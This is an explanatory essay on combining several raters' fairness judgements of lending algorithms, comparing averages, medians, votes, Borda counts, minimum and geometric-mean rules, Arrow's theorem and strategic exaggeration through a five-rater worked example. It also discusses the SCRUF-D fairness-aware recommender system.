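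Asking raters for weights instead of overall scores removes part of the difficulty, because the analyst then calculates every rating from the same criterion scores. An algorithm that scores 0 on every criterion gets a rating of 0 from everyone, and one that scores 1 on every criterion gets a 1, so nobody can be a strict or lenient marker. This makes the scales uniform, but the analyst must still assume that the distance from 0 to 1 means as much to one rater as to another.

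### Why each rater should count equally

Harsanyi proved that the group's value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, he did not identify how much influence each person has in that sum. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), a theorem of this kind cannot guarantee equal influence unless the scale of each person's utility has a meaning of its own. Doubling R5's ratings has the same effect on the ranking as doubling R5's influence, so "everyone counts equally" has no definite meaning until the assessor has fixed the scales.

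A common solution is relative utilitarianism, which assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best, then adds the scores across the group. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, reports that Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their approach compares what the group does across profiles. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule from a single profile by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's assumptions.

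One condition for combining preferences requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences and everyone else is indifferent. The strength of a person's preference is the difference between the two lotteries' values on that person's 0-to-1 scale.

Suppose a panel of only R1 and R5 compares two algorithms with the same score on equal opportunity. The first scores 0.5 higher on calibration and 0.3 lower on demographic parity. R1 prefers the first by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.27, and R5 prefers the second by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Because these preferences are equal and opposite, impartiality requires a tie. Harsanyi's formula multiplies each preference by that member's influence, so it gives a tie only if R1 and R5 have equal influence. In a larger group, the same reasoning applies to each pair.

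Karni (2003), in *Impartiality and interpersonal comparisons of variations in well-being*, describes impartiality as "equal treatment of equal claims" and shows that it entails comparing changes in different people's well-being. Such comparisons need an ethical basis. Karni and Weymark choose to treat people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that this idea rests on ethical principle, not scientific evidence. Applied to fairness ratings, this assumption means that someone who sees little difference between the best and worst algorithms counts as much as someone who sees a large one.

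The options used as the best and worst end points can decide the result. If A and B are the only options, each rater's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0. A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and relative utilitarianism amounts to a majority vote. If a third algorithm that scores 0 on every criterion is added, it becomes everyone's worst option, and B wins by 0.91 to 0.75, even though nobody would choose the third algorithm. An assessor should therefore set the end points before seeing the options. The basic model does this automatically if the end points are an algorithm that scores 0 on every criterion and one that scores 1 on every criterion. In that case, the plain average of the original ratings is the same as relative utilitarianism, and B wins by 0.66 to 0.536. However, the top end point may be unattainable because the three criteria can conflict.

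Karni and Weymark's proof also requires independent prospects, a condition the running example does not satisfy. With five raters and only three criteria, no change in the criterion scores can leave three of the raters indifferent. Two raters therefore can never disagree while the other three are indifferent, so the impartiality condition never applies.

For the same reason, the social weights do not show which raters had influence. An average of R1, R2 and R5 alone, with influences of about 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39, also produces social weights of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. It would give every algorithm the same collective score as the average of all five, even though R3 and R4 would have no influence. Nobody could detect this from the collective scores until a rater changed their weights.

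The case for equal influence in a small panel with few criteria therefore depends on anonymity, the requirement that the result stay the same when raters swap their weights. Anonymity is appropriate if the raters take part as equals, for instance as citizens who will all live under the same rule. It is harder to defend if some raters know much more than others. Fioravanti suggests giving more experienced people greater influence in such cases, but this suits criterion scores better than weights.

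## Medians, votes and minimum rules

Averaging is not the only rule that treats the five raters equally. The main alternatives disagree with it, and with each other, about algorithms A and B:

| Rule | Input | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Ahead | Fair at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Ratings | 0.536 | 0.66 | B | B only |
| Median | Ratings | 0.66 | 0.61 | A | Both |
| Votes for "fair" | Yes/no judgements | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | B | Both |
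| Pairwise majority | Rankings | 3 votes | 2 votes | A | No verdict |
| Borda count | Rankings | 3 points | 2 points | A | No verdict |
| Minimum | Ratings | 0.25 | 0.56 | B | Neither |
| Geometric mean | Ratings | 0.49 | 0.65 | B | B only |

Most of the disagreement arises because R1, R2 and R3 prefer A by only 0.21, 0.05 and 0.08, while R4 and R5 prefer B by 0.43 and 0.53. Counting preferences puts A ahead, but adding up their sizes puts B ahead. B also gets more "fair" votes, but this is because R2 and R3 consider B fair despite preferring A, whereas R4 and R5 do not consider A fair.

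### The median

To find the median, put the ratings in order and take the middle one. (An even number of raters leaves two in the middle, so the assessor needs a convention for choosing between them.)

| | Highest | 2nd | 3rd (median) | 4th | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A leads in the middle column and nowhere else, so its higher median is thin support for choosing it.

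Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki advocate median grades for elections, a method they call "majority judgment". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that an absolute majority would reject any grade outside the middle as too high or too low. For example, three of the five raters think A's average of 0.536 is too low. No rater puts A between 0.32 and 0.66.

The median also needs less comparability between raters than the average does. Raters must mean the same thing by a rating of 0.66, but the distances between ratings don't matter. If everyone squared their ratings, A would still have the higher median.

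If R4 and R5 lowered their ratings of A to 0, the median would stay at 0.66. This makes the median resistant to exaggeration, but the drawback is that a minority's strong objection has no more effect than a mild one.

Medians often tie when the scale is coarse. On a scale that divides the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal slices, A's ratings become 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2, and B's become 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4. Both medians are 5. One tie-break removes a 5 from each list and compares the lower of the two ratings now in the middle. That gives A a 3 and B a 5, so B wins, although A had the higher median before rounding.

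If we take the median of the raters' weights for each criterion, the medians may not sum to 1. Here they are 0.2 for demographic parity, 0.3 for equal opportunity and 0.3 for calibration, so an algorithm that met every criterion perfectly would score only 0.8. With these weights, A scores 0.52 and B 0.49, and both are judged unfair. Dividing each weight by 0.8 makes the weights sum to 1 and raises the scores to 0.65 and 0.61, which changes both verdicts to fair.

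This repair gives up independence between criteria. If R1 moved 0.1 from calibration to equal opportunity, the rescaled weight on demographic parity would fall from 0.25 to 0.22, even though nobody changed their weight on it.

### Votes on "fair" or "unfair"

If all raters use the same threshold, an algorithm receives at least k votes for "fair" exactly when its k-th highest rating reaches that threshold. With five raters, a majority therefore considers an algorithm fair exactly when its median rating reaches the threshold. If four votes are required, the fourth-highest rating must reach it. B passes with a fourth-highest rating of exactly 0.60, and A fails with 0.32. Unanimity requires the lowest rating to reach the threshold, and neither algorithm passes.

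The median and the majority vote agree on which algorithms pass, but they can rank the algorithms differently. B leads by four votes to three at a threshold of 0.6, but A leads by three to two at 0.65. Choosing the algorithm with the most "fair" votes is a form of approval voting, in which voters can support as many options as they like.

Yes/no votes need no common scale, but they discard a lot of information. If all five raters considered both algorithms fair but preferred A, the vote would be a tie.

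One argument for majority voting is that the majority can be more likely to be right than any one voter. By Condorcet's jury theorem, this is true when a yes/no question has a correct answer and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of finding it. The majority's chance of being right then approaches certainty as the group grows. If each of five independent raters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

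This supports putting factual questions to a vote, such as whether the lender's repayment records are reliable. It gives little support for voting on the weights, because there is probably no correct weight for calibration independent of what people value. Even on factual questions, raters who all read the same briefing may share its mistakes.

### Pairwise majority and the Borda count

Pairwise majority compares two algorithms at a time and favours the one that more raters prefer. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies universal domain, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that when voters switch towards an option, the result never moves against it, and any existing tie breaks in its favour.

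May's conditions assume that a vote has no strength. The Rae–Taylor theorem offers a utilitarian defence of majority rule but assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, total utility is highest if each person's voting power is proportional to their stake. If the gap between a rater's two ratings is treated as their stake, A gets 0.21 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.34 and B gets 0.43 + 0.53 = 0.96. Dividing the difference of 0.62 by the five raters gives 0.124, which is B's lead in the averages.

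A majority can also reject an algorithm because of how it affects them. Estornell, in *Popularizing Fairness*, calls a group-fair model popular if most of the people it affects prefer their chances under it to those under the conventional model. Leading methods for building group-fair models often produce models that fail this test. The test measures which model people prefer for themselves, not whether they think the model is fair, so a lender should be clear about which question it is asking applicants.

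The Borda count gives an algorithm one point for every algorithm that a rater places below it. With two options this is the same as pairwise majority. With three, another algorithm can change the order of A and B. Suppose an engineer submits B-minus, a copy of B that scores 0.1 lower on every criterion. R1, R2 and R3 rank the algorithms A, B, B-minus, while R4 and R5 rank them B, B-minus, A:

| | Points from R1–R3 | Points from R4 and R5 | Total |
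|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B-minus | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B and everyone thinks B-minus is worse than B. A supplier who wanted to sell B could exploit this.

Borda's response has some merit. R4 and R5 place another algorithm between B and A, which is some evidence that their preference is strong. But that evidence depends on which algorithms are on the list. If the engineer had submitted a slightly worse copy of A instead, A would have won by 8 points to 6.

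### The minimum and the geometric mean

The minimum rule gives an algorithm its lowest individual rating. Welfare economists call this maximin, a version of John Rawls's difference principle that judges a society by the position of its worst-off member. The rule requires knowing whether one person's rating is higher than another's, but not by how much. B wins because its lowest rating is 0.56, from R1, while A's lowest is 0.25, from R5.

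The rule protects any rater who strongly objects, but higher ratings from everyone else don't change the collective score. If R1 to R4 all raised their ratings of A to 1, its score would still be 0.25. Leximin partly corrects this by comparing the second-lowest ratings when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The minimum rule is very demanding with large panels. If each rater independently has a 10% chance of rating an algorithm below 0.6, the algorithm passes a panel of five with probability 0.59 and a panel of fifty with probability 0.005. Under the basic model, a rating is a weighted sum that can't fall below the lowest criterion score, and it equals that score when a rater cares only about the algorithm's weakest criterion. As a panel becomes more varied, the minimum rule therefore approaches a test of each algorithm's worst criterion. The lender may be unable to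 pass such a test, because the three criteria conflict when base rates differ.

The geometric mean is a compromise between the average and the minimum. For n ratings it is

(r₁ × r₂ × ... × r_n)^(1/n)

The geometric mean equals the average when all ratings are the same and is lower otherwise. A's ratings are widely spread, so its geometric mean is 0.49, compared with an average of 0.536. B's geometric mean is only about 0.01 below its average. A very low rating lowers the geometric mean much more than the average. If R5's rating of A fell from 0.25 to 0.01, the average would fall by about 0.05 and the geometric mean by 0.23, to 0.26. A single rating of 0 would make the geometric mean 0.

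Multiplying ratings has the advantage that the order doesn't depend on the units each rater uses. If R5 halved every rating, the geometric means of A and B would fall by the same proportion and B would stay ahead. But each rater's scale needs a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to one rater's ratings can change the order.

John Nash's theory of bargaining uses the same product, with each person's gain measured from what they would get without an agreement. In *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) apply it to problems in which several parties have their own objectives, such as a regulator who wants safe drone routes and an operator who wants cheap ones. They show that the mean across parties can improve while one party loses heavily. In one example, two parties have no optimal solution in common, and one set of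 solutions is close to what the first party wants but far from what the second wants.

Zhao and colleagues prove that their product-based score satisfies four axioms. One of these, balance preference, favours evenly shared gains. Someone who thinks a large benefit to one party can outweigh a smaller loss to another would reject that axiom, so the proof does not establish whether multiplying is better than averaging. The score also depends on the rating from which gains are measured. If the worst acceptable rating in the running example were 0.2 instead of 0, the geometric mean of the gains would be 0.24 for A and 0.45 for B, a much wider relative gap than with 0.

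### How majority votes can cycle

Pairwise majority has a more serious problem once there are three algorithms. Take three raters who each care about one criterion, and call them P (demographic parity), O (equal opportunity) and C (calibration). They compare algorithms X, Y and Z, whose criterion scores are therefore also the raters' ratings:

| | P | O | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
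| Y | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

P and O prefer X to Y, P and C prefer Y to Z, and O and C prefer Z to X. Every algorithm therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the lender holds the votes in sequence and drops the loser each time, the order of the votes decides the result. Z wins if the first vote is X against Y, while X wins if it is Y against Z.

Such cycles do not require single-minded raters. The five raters in the running example also produce one:

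| Rater | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.58 | Y, Z, X |
| R2 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.62 | Z, X, Y |
| R3 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | Z, Y, X |
| R4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.22 | X, Y, Z |
| R5 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.18 | X, Y, Z |

Algorithm X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by three votes to two. A Borda count does not pick a winner either, because all three algorithms get five points.

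How often cycles occur depends on how opinions are distributed. If three raters each rank three algorithms without ties, and every ranking is equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) produce a cycle. The share rises with more raters or algorithms. But real opinions are not spread so evenly, and even a slightly uneven spread can make cycles much rarer.

Cycles cannot occur if an odd number of raters weigh only two criteria and nobody rates two algorithms equally. Each rater gives weight w to one criterion and 1 − w to the other. The difference between her ratings of two algorithms is a linear function of w, so it changes sign at most once as w increases. If the raters are ordered by w, those who prefer one of the two algorithms therefore all come before those who prefer the other. The middle rater is always in the majority, so the group's ranking is the same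 as hers, but this is not guaranteed with a third criterion.

In 1948 Duncan Black found a more general condition, which is that the options can be placed in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majorities then never cycle, and the median person's favourite beats every other option. Some theorists think discussion helps groups meet this condition by getting people to agree on what the disagreement is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experiments comparing preferences before and after deliberation are consistent with this idea but that it needs more testing.

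### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the solution, but Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based only on rankings has some defect of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions, which for rankings of algorithms are:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking, possibly with ties.
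- Weak Pareto: if every rater ranks one algorithm above another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two algorithms depends only on how the raters rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no rater whose strict preferences always become the group's.

With at least two raters and three algorithms, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails ordering, and the Borda count fails independence. Copying R1's ranking would make R1 a dictator. A rule that gives the same ranking whatever the raters think violates weak Pareto.

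The cycle contains the main step of a proof. A group of raters is decisive if the collective ranking places one algorithm above another whenever all the group's members do. By weak Pareto, the whole panel is decisive. Suppose any decisive group is split in two, with one part holding P's ranking, the other holding O's, and everyone outside the group holding C's. Both parts prefer X to Y, so the collective ranking places X above Y.

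If the collective ranking places X above Z, the part with P's ranking has prevailed on that pair against everybody else. Otherwise, Z is at least as high as X, and since X is above Y, Z must be above Y too. The part with O's ranking has then prevailed against everybody else on Z and Y. A further lemma shows that any group that can prevail in this way on one pair is decisive on every pair, so one of the two parts is decisive by itself. Repeating the division eventually leaves a single decisive rater, who is a dictator.

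Universal domain applies to fairness ratings of X, Y and Z, because suitable weights can produce all six strict rankings and the assessor cannot exclude any of them in advance. Weighted sums do rule out some other opinions. For example, nobody who uses the basic model can prefer B-minus to B.

The theorem also applies to a single person who combines criteria, so P, O and C could be criteria instead of people. A rater who preferred whichever algorithm did better on most criteria would then have the same cyclic preferences. The weighted sum avoids the cycle by using the sizes of the scores.

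### What ratings add and what they require

Arrow restricted his theorem to rankings because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. If such comparisons are possible, the impossibility no longer holds. Suppose engineers raise X's calibration score from 0.1 to 0.4. P, O and C rank the algorithms as before, so their majorities still cycle. But X now has the highest average, up from 0.5 to 0.6, and the highest minimum, up from 0.1 to 0.4, while Y and Z keep averages of 0.5 and minimums of 0.1.

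According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any of several kinds of comparability between raters is enough to satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions. The minimum rule works if levels are comparable, and the average works if units are. If raters share only a dividing line between fair and unfair, the group can rank options by how many raters consider each one unfair and let a fixed person break ties. That person is not a dictator, because she decides only when the counts are equal.

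Ratings guarantee a consistent ranking under each rule, but they do not make the rules agree. For the five raters, the results are:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | X, Y, Z |
| Median | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 | Z, Y, X |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.18 | Y, X, Z |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.38 | X, Y, Z |

Every algorithm wins under at least one rule. A theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers narrows the choice of rule when both levels and units are comparable. It adds anonymity, a stronger Pareto principle, minimal equity and separability to Arrow's conditions. Minimal equity requires that the person who will be best off anyway does not always get their way. Separability requires that people who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the ranking. The only rules that meet all these conditions are leximin and those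 that rank by the sum of ratings, except possibly when sums are equal.

The median fails separability. Suppose one rater gives two algorithms 0.1 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.4. If a third rater gives both 0.9, the medians are 0.5 and 0.4. If the third gives both 0, the medians are 0.1 and 0.2, and the order reverses. The theorem does not cover the geometric mean, because it applies only to rules whose rankings stay the same when everyone's ratings rise by the same amount, and such a rise can change the order of geometric means.

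These methods require ratings to be comparable across raters, even when the ratings are grades in words. In *Grading in Groups*, Morreau imagines two candidates who take the same two tests. Jack gets a B on both, while Jill gets a B and a D. But one examiner gives a B for 60%, and the other requires 85% for a B and may give a D for 65%. Jack could have scored 63% and 88%, and Jill 89% and 64%, which would give Jill the higher total despite her worse grades.

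Morreau proves that if nothing is known about where graders set the thresholds between grades, no grading rule that meets Arrow-style conditions can reliably reflect what they think. If all graders are known to use the same thresholds, a reliable rule may exist. A panel that labels algorithms "very fair", "fair" or "unfair" should therefore agree on what the labels mean before it starts rating, perhaps by grading a few sample algorithms together.

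The same difficulty arises between criteria. In *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, Boyer Kassem (2026) considers a scientist who judges rival theories on several weighted criteria. Boyer Kassem assumes that one scale, such as "excellent" to "poor", applies to all the criteria. The equivalent assumption in the running example is that 0.7 on equal opportunity is as good as 0.7 on calibration. Whether that is true depends largely on the formulas the analyst chooses for the criterion scores.

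### Voting rules in a recommender system

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder and elsewhere have tested several of these rules in their system SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic), which adjusts the lists that a recommender algorithm produces. *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (2025) describes it as a two-stage procedure. Each fairness concern has its own software agent, which scores how fair recent recommendations have been and ranks the available items. When a user arrives, an allocation step chooses which agents take part. A voting rule then combines their rankings with the recommender's own.

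Aird, All and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, compared four rules:

- Rescoring adds a fixed bonus to the scores of protected items and sums the results.
- Borda adds up points based on ranks.
- Copeland orders items by how many pairwise majority contests they win.
- Ranked Pairs accepts the largest pairwise majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle.

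One dataset was synthetic, with 500 users and 5,000 items. The other covered 4,005 lenders and 110,371 lending actions on Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to entrepreneurs. On Kiva, one agent promoted loans in a protected size category, about 4% of the total, with a target of 30% of each list. The other promoted loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates, with a target of 20%. Both agents measured fairness as the share of protected items relative to the target.

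The rules traded accuracy against fairness in roughly this order:

| Data | Most accurate, least fair | | | Least accurate, most fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Ranked Pairs | Rescoring | Borda | Copeland |
| Kiva | Rescoring | Borda | Ranked Pairs | Copeland |

On the synthetic data, one version of rescoring was both fairer and more accurate than Ranked Pairs, and on Kiva another version outperformed Borda. The synthetic data had no real user choices to predict, so "accuracy" there means closeness to the recommender's original lists.

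Ranked Pairs' position probably shifted because of how the rule handled ties. The agents did not distinguish among protected items, so their rankings contained many ties. Copeland counted a tie as half a win, while Ranked Pairs broke ties at random, which often allowed the recommender's order to prevail. As a result, the two rules produced very different lists even though both used the same pairwise majorities. An assessor who lets people rank algorithms as equal should decide how to treat ties before the vote.

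Allocation mattered most when all the agents took part at once and divided their influence. Under the two pairwise rules, the recommender usually outvoted them. Borda and rescoring reduced this because they added up the agents' contributions. The Least Fair allocation gave each turn to the agent with the lowest fairness score, much as the minimum rule follows the least satisfied rater. Aird and colleagues found that an agent whose target was hard to reach could keep getting turns while the other got too few. When users arrived in groups with different interests, Least Fair improved fairness but substantially reduced accuracy.

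They called the study very preliminary because it was the first to evaluate this trade-off for several fairness objectives within a social choice framework. They also said that agents with different definitions of fairness were a priority for later work. Aird (2024) later combined three agents with three different definitions, using film ratings from MovieLens and the Kiva loans, and compared Borda, Copeland and rescoring. The experiments showed that the system can pursue several definitions at once.

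Aird, Stefancova and colleagues (2025) added individual fairness for providers, the people or organisations whose items the system recommends. In *Integrating Individual and Group Fairness for Recommender Systems through Social Choice*, they report that individual and group objectives could be optimised together on several datasets. Individual fairness rose with group fairness for some groups, but fell as group fairness rose for others. Adding an agent for individual fairness can therefore help one group's agent and hinder another's.

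### From software agents to human raters

The arithmetic of the voting rules is the same whoever casts the votes. Pairwise rules can shut out a minority of people as they shut out the fairness agents, and additive rules let small contributions accumulate. But the accuracy and fairness figures are weak evidence of how a human panel would behave.

In *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice*, Burke, Voida and colleagues describe the agents as concerns that arise within an organisation, "not actors in a traditional sense". They expect such concerns to be few and to have little reason to game the rule, because all of them should serve the organisation's mission. Human raters may have more reason to game it, since they may want a particular algorithm to win. The agents also report fairness on a standard 0 to 1 scale chosen by their designers, so their scores are comparable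 largely by design, whereas an assessor has to establish that people's ratings are comparable.

SCRUF-D also makes thousands of decisions, which lets agents take turns. Burke and colleagues describe a simple version in which the system picks one agent at random each time and follows its ranking. Over many recommendations, every concern gets its share of the decisions. A lender choosing one algorithm for a year makes only one decision. Picking a rater at random would choose A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the raters who preferred the algorithm that wasn't chosen would have the other one for the whole year.

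Real disagreements inside an organisation may be harder to reconcile than those assumed in the experiments. Smith, Buhayh and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees for *The Many Faces of Fairness* (2023) and found that their ways of pursuing fairness were in tension. Burke and colleagues suggest, for example, that fairness to an entrepreneur could mean rewarding a good business plan, while fairness to Kiva's global mission could mean favouring neglected regions. *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations* points out that somebody still has to decide which of these concerns gets an agent and which voting rule combines them.

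## Exaggerated ratings and outvoted minorities

Human raters, unlike software agents, may misreport their views to get the verdict they want. R2 rates algorithm A at 0.66 and considers it fair, but the average of the five ratings is 0.536, below the threshold of 0.6. If R2 reports 1.0 instead, the average rises to 0.604 and the verdict on A changes to fair. Any rating of 0.98 or higher would also change the verdict.

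One rater among n can move an average by at most 1/n of the scale, which is 0.2 on a panel of five and 0.002 on a panel of 500. A single exaggerated rating therefore matters mainly in small panels and close verdicts. A larger panel does not protect against exaggeration by many people, because 100 members out of 500 who copy R2 move the average as far as R2 alone does on a panel of five.

Asking for weights instead of overall scores limits the effect of exaggeration. R2's most favourable report for A puts all the weight on calibration, which gives A a rating of 0.9. The average is then 0.584, and the verdict is still that A is unfair. But if R1 also puts all the weight on calibration, the average reaches 0.61 and A passes.

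Suppose all five raters use their weights to favour their preferred algorithm as much as possible. R1, R2 and R3 put all their weight on calibration, and R4 and R5 put all theirs on demographic parity. The social weights become 0.4 for demographic parity, 0 for equal opportunity and 0.6 for calibration. Both algorithms then score 0.62, so B loses its lead of 0.124. Equal opportunity no longer affects the verdict, although it is the criterion R2 cares about most.

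### When everyone exaggerates

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which nobody can gain by changing their own report alone. Assume that each rater wants the collective score to be as close as possible to their true rating. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, work out the best reply to everyone else's reports. With equal influence, it is

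best report = n × (own true rating) − (sum of the others' reports)

or the nearest number the scale allows. When the others are honest, R2's best report for A is 5 × 0.66 − 2.02 = 1.28, so R2 reports 1. R4 and R5 then have a reason to report 0, and the exaggeration spreads.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, prove that if all true ratings differ, at most one rater in an equilibrium stops short of the limits of the scale. That rater, if there is one, gets exactly the collective score they want. The theorem also covers lists of weights, where reaching the limit means giving at least one criterion no weight. For overall scores, the five raters end up here:

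| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.536 |
| A, equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B, honest | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| B, equilibrium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

Both algorithms are now exactly at the threshold. If the raters care only about which algorithm wins, each gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other. Averaging then becomes a majority vote, which A wins.

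Raters do not need to know each other's true opinions to get there. Li and colleagues show that they can reach an equilibrium by taking turns to adjust, as long as each can see the others' latest reports. Every selfish adjustment lowers the same quantity,

x̄² − (2/n) Σ_i t_i × x_i

where x_i is a rater's report, t_i the true rating and x̄ the average report, so the process cannot go round in circles. This is another reason to keep ratings private when raters discuss an algorithm.

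How far people behave this way in practice depends on how easily they can see the advantage. In Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment on dividing a budget (*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, 2021), participants behaved as predicted under averaging when they could easily identify the equilibrium strategies. Organisations still use averages. Li and colleagues mention that averages are easy to explain and give people with extreme views a voice.

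### Why the median resists exaggeration

A's median rating is 0.66, which is R2's rating. R1 and R3 think this is too low, but they already rate A above it, so raising their ratings changes nothing. R4 and R5 think it is too high, but they already rate A below it, so lowering their ratings changes nothing either. Any of the four could move the median only by rating A on the other side of it, which would push the median further from the score they want. No group of raters can change their ratings in a way that benefits all of them either, as the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains.

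The argument relies on single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater likes a collective score less the further it is from their own rating in either direction. For such preferences, Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified every rule that is anonymous, efficient (no other score would suit someone better and nobody worse) and strategy-proof (nobody ever gains by misreporting). These rules take the median of the n ratings and n − 1 fixed numbers, called phantom votes, which the assessor chooses in advance. Putting half the phantom votes at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median, as *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) notes. Putting them all at 0 gives the minimum.

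Phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give both A and B a collective score of 0.60 when raters are honest. Averaging gives the same score when everyone exaggerates, and Renault and Trannoy prove that this holds in general. A lender who expects exaggeration could use the phantom formula from the start and get the same scores, without putting raters who don't think strategically at a disadvantage.

Moulin presented his result as a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship if there are at least three possible winners and people may rank them in any order. His approach works for scoring a single algorithm, but not for choosing between several. For example, the algorithms X, Y and Z from the voting cycle have medians of 0.46, 0.50 and 0.58, so Z wins, although R1 prefers Y. If R1 lowers their rating of Z from 0.58 to 0, Z's median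 falls to 0.22 and Y wins.

Taking the median limits the effect of exaggerated ratings, but it also makes a strong objection count no more than a mild one. When raters report weights for the criteria, this protection is incomplete, because rescaling the medians to sum to 1 lets raters influence one criterion's final weight through the weight they report for another.

### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest, as in many judged sports, looks like a compromise. A scores 0.553 with honest ratings and 0.59 if R2 reports 1.0, so it fails either way. R2's 1.0 is dropped but still raises the score, because R1's 0.77 is no longer the highest rating and is now included in the average.

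Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, prove that trimming does not remove the incentive to exaggerate unless it leaves only the median. They look for reports that no group of raters could change to the benefit of all its members. (The ordinary Nash equilibrium is little use here, because if everyone gives the same rating, no single person can move a trimmed mean.) Applied to the running example, their theorem gives the following scores:

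| | A, honest | A, strategic | B, honest | B, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.536 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.553 | 0.66 | 0.653 | 0.61 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

When raters are strategic, the trimmed mean gives the same scores as the median in this example, so A passes comfortably and beats B. Trimming meant to stop R2 from exaggerating would give R2 exactly the score R2 wanted.

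Louis and colleagues tested the theory on groups of five people. When they trimmed more of the extreme reports, the results moved towards the median person's favourite, as predicted. Participants exaggerated somewhat less, but not by enough to change the pattern. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), also reports that trimming raises the average payoff and lowers the payoff of the worst-off participant.

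Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analysed 29,383 scores from freestyle skiing in the halfpipe. Until the 2018/19 season, organisers averaged the scores of five judges. They then switched to panels of six or seven and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel did, on a 100-point scale. Afterwards the gap was 0.125 points, which could be due to chance. The gap fell by 66%, whereas adding a sixth judge could have reduced it by at most 20%.

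The evidence is weaker than those two figures suggest. The reduction was not statistically significant over the whole dataset, and at around the same time organisers introduced an automatic alert for scores far from the others. Ski judges, unlike anonymous raters of a lending algorithm, also have reputations to protect, because everyone can see on the results sheet which scores were struck out.

### Outliers and honest dissent

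Some assessors go further and discard any rating far from the others. Suppose they drop ratings more than 0.3 from the median. B keeps all its ratings, but A loses 0.32 and 0.25. A's remaining three ratings average 0.70, so A now passes and beats B. The rule has removed the only two objections to A, even though R4 and R5, who raised them, reported honestly.

Borowiecki and Law (2026), in *Fairness Trade-offs in Expert Evaluation*, explain that a cleverer formula will not necessarily solve this, because sincere minority judgement and strategic manipulation can produce the same pattern of scores. A rule based only on scores may therefore reduce manipulation but also suppress legitimate dissent. A rating of 0.25 for A could come from R5, who cares about demographic parity, or from someone who honestly rates A at 0.55 and wants to lower its collective rating.

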